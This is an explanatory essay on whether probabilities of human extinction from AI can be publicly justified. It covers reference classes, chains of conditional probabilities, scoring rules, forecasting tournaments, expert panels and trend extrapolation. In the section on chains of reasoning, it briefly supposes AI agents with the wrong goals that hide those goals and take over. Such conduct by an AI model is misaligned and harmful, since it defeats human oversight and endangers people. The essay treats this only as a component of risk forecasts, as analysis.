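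Alexander has defended a person's right to hold and state a credence about extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor never disputed. He has not shown how a government should answer people who ask it to justify restricting them. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a forecast only with past cases, a theory, or their own judgement backed by a good track record.

### Past cases and the choice of reference class

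An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who might live in the same city, be the same age or drive the same model of car. Every event belongs to many such classes, which give different frequencies, and the data do not determine which class is the right one. This is called the reference class problem. It is mild for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimates might vary by about 20%.

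Choosing a reference class is harder for more unusual events. No country had ever left the euro as of 2015, but Tetlock observed that forecasters could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extinction by AI differs from this case only in degree, but they think the difference is enormous. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps forecasters estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

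One reader who commented on AI as Normal Technology proposed using encounters between societies of unequal power, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as a reference class. These encounters are relevant to what happens once AI systems are both more capable than people and independent of them but, as the reader acknowledged, somebody still has to predict when AI will be either. Alexander starts instead from the many technologies that have not destroyed the world, which gives a low probability of catastrophe. He then raises it because AI seems more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts does. Both steps are sensible, but he can't determine from the history of technology how far to raise the probability.

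Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough to justify a probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The deaths per attack follow a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Extending the line until the death toll equals the world's population gives a 3 in a billion chance of a terrorist attack causing extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more. Over that distance, changing the exponent that sets the slope by 0.1 changes the answer fivefold. The researchers who collected the data found that the exponent had varied between 1.5 and 3.

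Another of the essay's readers replied that officials who lack a good reference class should use the closest ones available, adjust for the differences and allow wide margins of error. This is good advice for forming a private credence, but it provides public justification only if the forecaster can also defend the adjustments. In forecasts of human extinction from AI, the adjustments account for most of the final number.

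### Theories and chains of reasoning

A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The estimate still involves a long extrapolation, but physics constrains every part of it. The estimate leaves out whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid, which titotal points out is much harder to estimate than how often such asteroids arrive.

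AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and it does not address loss of control.

Many people use a chain of conditional probabilities instead. In the comments on AI as Normal Technology, one reader offered these figures for the next century, each assuming the ones before it:

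| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI | 95% |
| Developers build powerful AI agents before it becomes easy to give them the intended goals | 65% |
| Some powerful agents end up with the wrong goals | 20% |
| Those agents are able to take over | 50% |
| No well-behaved AI stops them | 15% |

The product is about 0.9%. A chain like this partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand, because critics can see each step and dispute it. But the numbers are still guesses, and the product is sensitive to them. Raising the last three to 40%, 75% and 30% gives 5.6%. The reader's own estimate was about a hundred times lower than 0.9%, at perhaps 1 in 10,000. He made this adjustment, the largest single one, for two reasons outside the chain. He thought that detailed predictions about the long-term future have a poor record, and that this one resembled the thinking of doomsday cults.

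Chains can also mislead when their steps are related. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver later acknowledged that this was far too low. titotal attributes the error to correlation between the stages, since a candidate who survives several of them is probably stronger than he first looked. The steps in an AI chain may be correlated too. If AI systems are much better than expected at hiding that they have the wrong goals, they may also be better at taking over.

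Writers who take the danger seriously concede much of this objection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits that probability into four components, reports finding no expert estimates for them, and uses "rough numerical guesses" instead. It declines to make any positive prediction.

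### Judgement without a visible method

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point to how widely the estimates vary. In the forecasting tournament they cite, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and many answers were far outside that range.

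The wording of a question can affect the answer even more than the choice of forecaster. titotal describes a survey of American college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The institute then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as death by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The respondents were members of the public, and people who work with probabilities every day may answer more consistently. But the result shows that someone can give a number on request without having held a definite credence beforehand.

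Disagreement does not prove that every estimate lacks support, since one of the tournament's forecasters may have excellent reasons for 3%. An official who has not studied the subject still needs some way to identify that forecaster, and averaging everybody's answers won't help if most of them share a bias. The official could look at past performance, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails too, for two reasons. The first is the reference class problem again. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her, because skill at forecasting elections tells us little about aliens. The second is that an ordinary record cannot reveal whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events.

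### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

AI as Normal Technology illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows the true probabilities but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different sets of events. F is the better forecaster, but according to the paper, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

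To check this, call G's floor ε, which is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε, which happens in a fraction ε of cases. In those cases G's expected extra penalty is

- (ε − *p*)² under the Brier score, and
- *p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)] under the logarithmic score.

Averaging over values of *p* from 0 to ε gives ε²/3 for Brier and about ε/4 for the logarithmic score. Multiplying by ε, because only that fraction of questions matters, gives F's average advantage per question, *d*:

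- Brier: *d* = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033
- Logarithmic: *d* ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

F has to show this tiny advantage against the luck in both records. The variance *V* of a single score works out at about 0.039 for Brier and 0.25 for the logarithmic score. With *N* questions each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √(2*V*/*N*). For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, *d* must be 1.645 times that, so

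*N* = 2*V* × (1.645/*d*)²

This gives about 2 billion questions each for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. The essay's footnote reasons correctly, but it keeps only the powers of ε, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, and ignores the constants. Its figure of a hundred million for the logarithmic score is roughly twenty times too small, and its trillion for the Brier score is about half the full figure, so including the constants strengthens the essay's case.

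The argument is much weaker because it assumes that F and G answer different questions. Forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same ones. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of the questions and score the same on them, so luck on those questions would cancel out. For the logarithmic score, the variance of the difference between their scores on one question falls to about ε²/4, and the number of questions required becomes 4 × 1.645²/ε². For the Brier score, the variance falls to about ε⁴/3 and the number of questions required becomes 3 × 1.645²/ε².

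| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's estimate, separate questions | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| With the constants, separate questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Shared questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Shared questions with a true probability below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

A hundred thousand resolved questions is still far more than any forecaster has answered about AI. The shared-question figures are also rough, because the result would depend on very few events. Among a thousand questions with true probabilities between 0 and 1%, only about five would resolve yes.

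G exaggerates only mildly, since the events she rounds up to 1% have an average probability of 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor care about the dispute between someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and someone who gives it one in a million. An exaggeration that large is easier to detect, provided somebody collects enough questions about unlikely events. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events and none of them happens, she has probably overestimated, because if her forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The claim that such a bias is "empirically undetectable" is therefore true of a record of mostly ordinary questions, though it doesn't hold for every record.

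A forecaster's record on a few hundred rare events, such as earthquakes and coups, would show whether she exaggerates small risks in general. That would be useful to know, and she could show the record to the public. It would not show that she is right about AI, because her accuracy on those events may be no guide to her accuracy on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring also pushes estimates upward. Because the logarithmic score so heavily penalizes giving zero probability to an event that then happens, they expect unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. They specify in a note that a proper score rewards reporting the mean of the range, when the median might better represent what the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. The mean is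 the right figure for a bet, and reporting it is not an exaggeration. But nearly all of it comes from the 10% possibility, so she should publicly justify giving that possibility a third of her credence.

### Speculative risks and ordinary ones

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in 2025 in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and added a distinction between speculative risks and others. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. They do not consider the risk of nuclear war speculative, because the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold and observation is unlikely to remove it. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful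 AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as speculative.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the distinction does not hold. A being with complete foreknowledge would give either nuclear war or the asteroid a probability of 0% or 100%. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree.

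By Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, the risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative, yet its 2% probability was very well justified because it came from measured positions and the laws of motion. Since a risk can be speculative in their sense and still have a well-founded probability, their case against p(doom) still depends on the lack of past cases and theory.

The comparison with nuclear war also raises a problem for that case. Governments spend heavily to prevent nuclear war without an agreed probability, and few people call that illegitimate. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that everyone knows nuclear weapons exist and what they do, so the public can accept the spending without a number. If so, a government can justify a policy by describing how the harm would come about. People who worry about AI could then try to do the same, and the argument would be about whether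 their description is believable.

The AI Futures Project draws a warning from early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and expected a pandemic. Others replied that this rested on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as well elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. Waiting for proof was a mistake. The group anticipates the complaint that it has picked one alarm that came true over the many that did not, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. It answers that it asks people only to use good judgement under uncertainty and not to assume that a danger is safe because it is uncertain.

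### Deciding without a probability

Several of the essay's readers put this point more simply, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast. By 2025 they were more cautious, writing that the effects of each policy are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that restricting access to powerful AI might make catastrophe more likely.

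They have a better defence than claiming to know that the risk is low, which is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. A government that leaves AI developers alone then does not need to justify a low estimate. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it assumes that leaving developers alone is the neutral option. If a company's product might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can also demand a justification, and "nobody can estimate the chance" is a poor one. One reader observed that if a spaceship landed tomorrow, people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population first and work out the probabilities later. Unlike Alexander's defence of credences, this reply concerns public justification, since it disputes who owes a justification to whom.

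Another common reply is that every decision implies a probability, whether or not anybody states it. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. It pays for itself if the chance of the catastrophe is above

$10 billion / $10 trillion = 0.1%

When a policy would restrict people, a government's refusal to adopt it may reveal nothing about how likely the government thinks a catastrophe is. If the government weighed only costs and benefits, refusing would mean acting as if the chance were too low to justify the policy. But governments also weigh other things. Searching every home in a city would catch some murderers, yet nobody concludes from the lack of such searches that officials think murder is rare. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they say it is unclear how to quantify the harm of violating the principle that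 restrictions need justification.

The reply is much stronger where policies conflict and no one's liberty is at stake. The Knight Institute essay mostly recommends policies that its authors expect to help whatever happens, such as funding research, requiring reports of incidents and protecting whistleblowers. But it also recommends that governments cautiously promote competition and open models, which its authors admit would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone who accepts that trade-off is estimating the risk, even without giving a number, because they must think such an AI unlikely or distant enough for the benefits to be worth it.

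Even a well-founded p(doom) could mislead an official. One reader gave the example of an asteroid that people are certain to deflect. The probability of disaster is zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. An expert whose p(doom) is 5% may think the risk would be 50% without precautions and expect governments to take them, so an official would be wrong to treat the 5% as a reason to relax. To choose a policy, the official needs two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without. The reader doubted that anyone could make the second forecast for AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, which leaves no clear baseline without safety work. Forecasters can still compare two specific policies, though the comparison needs as much justification as any other forecast.

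Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more specific about how much justification a policy needs. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they write that a policy needs more support if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They regard American controls on chip exports as modest and a licensing system for AI models as much more demanding. They do not rule out precaution.

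Their graded standard leaves more room for uncertain forecasts than the 2024 essay did. If more burdensome policies require stronger evidence, weak evidence may be enough to justify a light one. They have also made nearer-term forecasts. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written with members of the AI Futures Project, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expect existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028, while AI systems continue to fail at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

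### Ranges of probability

Some risk specialists avoid single numbers. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes interval probabilities, in which an evaluator unsure how often a model gives false information might say "between 25% and 50%" instead of 40%. The width of the range shows how much the evaluator knows, which Alexander's example of the three coins leaves out.

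A range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision if all of it lies on one side of the break-even point. The tournament's median expert and median superforecaster gave estimates of 3% and 0.38%, about an eightfold difference, but both were above the 0.1% at which the imaginary $10 billion measure pays for itself. Both could therefore support it without resolving their disagreement. If the measure cost $100 billion, the break-even point would be 1%, and only the expert's estimate would justify it.

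Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions that depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject. The most promising reply to this demand for public justification is to choose policies that are worthwhile at every probability a reasonable person might hold, since such policies do not depend on any one estimate. *Radical Optionality* takes a related approach, arguing that governments should keep their options open because there is a "real possibility" of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. That premise is vaguer than a 10% forecast but harder for a sceptic to reject.

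Using a range instead of a single probability doesn't remove the problem, because the ends of the range also need justifying. A forecaster who can't justify choosing 3% over 1% can't justify making 1% the lower limit either. A range that included every answer people give might run from 1 in 30 million to well above 10%, and hardly any costly policy would be worthwhile at every probability in it. Evidence may not narrow a range much either. Suppose a range runs from 0.01% to 10%, and researchers observe something that is ten times as likely if AI will be catastrophic as if it will not. Multiplying the odds at each end by ten gives a new range of about 0.1% to 53%. Both ends have risen, but the odds at the top are still more than a thousand times the odds at the bottom.

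When a probability range includes values above and below the break-even point, officials need another rule for deciding whether to act. They might plan for the worst end of the range, but that would justify almost any precaution. If they instead acted only when the whole range supported action, they would take almost no precautions. Forecasters cannot choose between these rules for them, because the choice is a political decision about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

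A government also cannot solve the problem by choosing a threshold and treating anything less probable as safe. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), which is about how institutions manage risk, distinguishes a person's credence from a claim that an institution can endorse and defend under audit, and warns that a probability threshold cannot turn a credence into such a claim. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. An institution that accepted every claim with a probability above 99% would accept that each ticket would lose, while knowing that one would win. If a regulator dismissed a thousand independent risks because each had only a 0.1% chance of happening, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would happen.

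## The case for scored human judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good track record can justify relying on a forecaster's judgement, but doubt that anyone has a relevant one for AI catastrophe. Philip Tetlock and the organisations that use his methods try to build such records by having forecasters give probabilities, such as 80%, to clearly defined events by fixed dates. These forecasts can be scored, whereas a commentator who says that AI "could transform the economy" can claim to have been right whatever happens. After a few hundred such forecasts, other people can see how good a forecaster is, whether she stays good, and whether a group of forecasters does better than its members.

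### What the Good Judgment Project found

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics in the early 2010s. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. The method did 40% better than the other teams and 60% better than the average of a control group whose members worked alone and without training.

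The project got much of its accuracy by selecting good forecasters. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that selection had the largest effect on how well teams did. The project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a participant in the middle of the field scored about as well as someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time. The best superforecasters scored about as well as someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time.

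The superforecasters did not fall back to the average after their first year, as they would have if their results had been luck. They were on the right side of 50% almost all the time, compared with 75% of days for the average participant. Some of this accuracy probably came from having excellent teammates, so it does not cleanly measure how well individual skill lasts.

Combining forecasts helps for a reason that has nothing to do with skill. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 0.7, which scores 0.09. In general,

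Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

The average of a group's forecasts therefore never scores worse than the members do on average, and it gains most when they disagree most. But averaging cannot remove an error that every member shares. If every member gives a probability of 0.1 to an event that happens, the variance is zero and the group scores 0.81, the same as each member.

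The project's questions usually resolved within about a year, and some of its daily forecasts were made shortly before the answer was known, when forecasting is easier. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav examined about 45,000 forecasts from each of two public platforms, Metaculus and PredictionBook, made between a day and ten years ahead. On any given question, later forecasts were generally more accurate. But people did no worse on questions that took longer to resolve, which may only be because they chose to write easy long-range questions. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance, and got answers ranging from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years depending on the method. There was no large set of resolved forecasts made more than ten years ahead to test.

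None of this shows that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues hoped in 2020 that it might, at least for the parts of AI progress that are hard to measure, and the Forecasting Research Institute tested the idea in 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already conceded that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome. The institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get around these problems. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others on nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run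 risk in general. In the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Phil Tetlock's research team promised questions with horizons of less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more.

The tournament had four stages. Participants wrote down their own forecasts and reasons, then revised them in teams. Superforecasters and experts exchanged views with each other only after months of work. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The institute paid for accurate forecasts of nearer events, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for arguments that persuaded other people. For questions about years after 2030, it paid participants to predict each other's forecasts.

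Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

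The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, but they had similar priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Few people changed their minds during the months of paid argument, even among the most active, the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It had hoped the argument would bring the two groups together. When it asked some of them again in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they mostly stood by their forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

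Participants have offered fairly mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. Others said they were tired by the time the two groups met, or that written comments were a poor way to argue about something so complicated. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

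Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% is the median forecast of 29 people who were willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction, so it may not represent the views of AI researchers in general.

### Rewards for predicting other forecasters

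A forecaster who gave an answer in 2022 about the year 2100 can't be paid when the outcome is known, and a correct prediction of extinction can never be rewarded. The institute instead uses reciprocal scoring, in which a participant gives her own forecast and also predicts what the other superforecasters and experts will say. The closer her predictions are to their answers, the better her score. The hope is that if everyone expects the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the right one.

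Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring on questions that later resolved. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict the events under an ordinary scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group that expected neither kind of score. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people take more care. The experiment can't show much about whether the consensus on a question about 2100 is right, because it could only use questions whose answers became known.

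An obvious weakness of the method is that if the whole group shares a bias, the participants who best predict that bias get the highest scores. Suppose a participant has found a good argument that the risk is 5% but expects everyone else to say 0.4%. To maximise her score, she should predict 0.4%. She can still report 5% as her own view, but that won't raise her score even if she is right.

The tournament participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%. Hadshar thinks this result would justify giving more weight to the lower estimates if reciprocal scores turned out to correlate with accuracy over decades, which nobody yet knows. But she also notes that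 superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have predicted each other well because they already knew each other's views.

Forecasts of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. The institute revised both its first report on its expert panel and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed such a question. A panelist who expects 30% of her colleagues to say that progress has been rapid is not giving rapid progress a 30% chance. She might be certain that it will be rapid but think that most of her colleagues won't admit it.

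### The questions that came due

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The count of 172 presumably treats each date as a separate question. The institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The benchmarks cover mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects and the comprehension of long texts.

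| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance will sometimes happen, but four in a row needs an explanation. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them, so it would be fairer to treat them as one or two large surprises than as four. Even so, all four errors were in the same direction. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of GPT-4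 at $63 million.

The climate questions weaken the case for trusting the experts' 3% on the grounds that they understood AI better. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their accuracy on AI may reflect greater knowledge, or just optimism about whatever technology they worked on. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

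Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly what would be expected from averaging alone. The medians did slightly better than predicting no change, but even after months of expert discussion there was no sign that they did better than extending the trend.

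### The expert panel in 2026

The members of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can correct their views more quickly, because they answer a survey every month. In the survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians:

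| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the year and came within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left. METR's later horizon of about a work week probably uses its usual 50% success rate, which gives longer horizons than 80% does, but the horizon will very likely end the year well above all three medians.

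The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in late 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Medians for different questions can conflict because a different person may be in the middle each time. Still, the answers suggest that many experts expected progress to slow down soon, as forecasters in 2022 also seem to have expected.

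People who follow these measurements for a living have made the same mistake. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes one case. Its author, who now works at METR, forecast AI's software engineering abilities for 2026 on January 14, and within weeks thought the forecasts much too conservative. Because the forecasts were specific and public, the author could see the mistake almost at once and say so. Tetlock's case for scoring depends on forecasters seeing and admitting their mistakes in this way.

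The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, they expected slower AI progress than the experts did. On this panel, their median dates were earlier than the experts', by two years for the eight-hour horizon and three years for AGI. The panel also rates how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06. The tournament and the panel recruited different experts, so the comparison across years is loose, but it suggests that superforecasters changed their views more after a year of results than they had after months of argument with experts.

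*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the vast majority of its panelists' forecasts still fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Since recent errors have mostly been underestimates, a reader could reasonably shift the panel's near-term forecasts towards faster progress. How far to shift its AGI date of 2050 is much less clear, because AGI may need ideas that nobody has had yet.

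### When near-term scores can settle a long-term argument

The institute also checked whether the tournament's more accurate forecasters held different views on the risk of extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship. More fundamentally, the test was unlikely to show much because the participants most worried about AI and those least worried had made similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators.

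If two camps give the same forecast, no outcome can favour either of them. Suppose an observer thinks that a worried camp and a relaxed camp are equally likely to have the better picture of AI. Both give 40% to some event by 2030. Whether or not it happens, the observer should still be at 50–50. If the worried camp had said 60% and the relaxed camp 20%, and the event happened, she should move to

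0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

in favour of the worried camp. An event that surprises everybody equally may show that both camps misjudged the pace of progress, but it leaves their disagreement where it was.

Finding questions on which the camps differ is hard. In a 2024 project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The institute asked them to work together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers they expected would change their minds the most. This seems a better use of a tournament than another round of general persuasion, because participants have to say in advance what would count against their views.

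One promising question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. An observer who had trusted the groups equally should move to 90% in favour of the experts if he does, but only to about 52% in favour of the superforecasters if he doesn't, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would. The question could therefore produce strong evidence about which group forecasts better, but by both groups' estimates it probably won't.

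Even that evidence would be about when AGI arrives, and most of the disagreement about extinction is about what happens afterwards. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high. To narrow that gap, forecasters would need scored questions about how very capable AI systems behave and how well people control them. The questions would have to be ones that worried and relaxed forecasters expect to be answered differently within a few years.

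## The case for extrapolating measured trends

In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts discussed their forecasts for months but showed no sign of beating an algorithm that extended the current trend. A forecaster might therefore skip the discussion and project the trend. Anyone can repeat such a projection and, with old data, check how far off the method would have been in the past. Forecasts based on judgement rarely allow this check for events decades away.

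### Forecasting 53 technologies from their own past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this check on a large scale. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Starting from past years, they estimated each technology's rate of improvement from the previous five yearly changes and projected it up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

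Rates of improvement varied enormously, with transistors getting about 39% cheaper each year and American milk about 2%. But once Farmer and Lafond had adjusted for how erratic each technology's costs were, the forecast errors grew with time in much the same way for all of them. A forecaster can therefore use data on dozens of other technologies to judge how far to trust a projection for a particular one. The price of solar panels, for example, had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond gave a roughly 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

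Their simplest model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. Suppose a forecaster estimates the average change from *m* past steps and projects it *s* steps ahead. If each shock has variance *K*², the variance of her error is

*K*² × (*s* + *s*²/*m*)

The *s* term comes from the future shocks, each of which adds *K*² to the variance. The *s*²/*m* term comes from the error in her estimate of the average change. Averaging *m* past changes gives that estimate a variance of *K*²/*m*, and applying the same estimate *s* times multiplies that variance by *s*².

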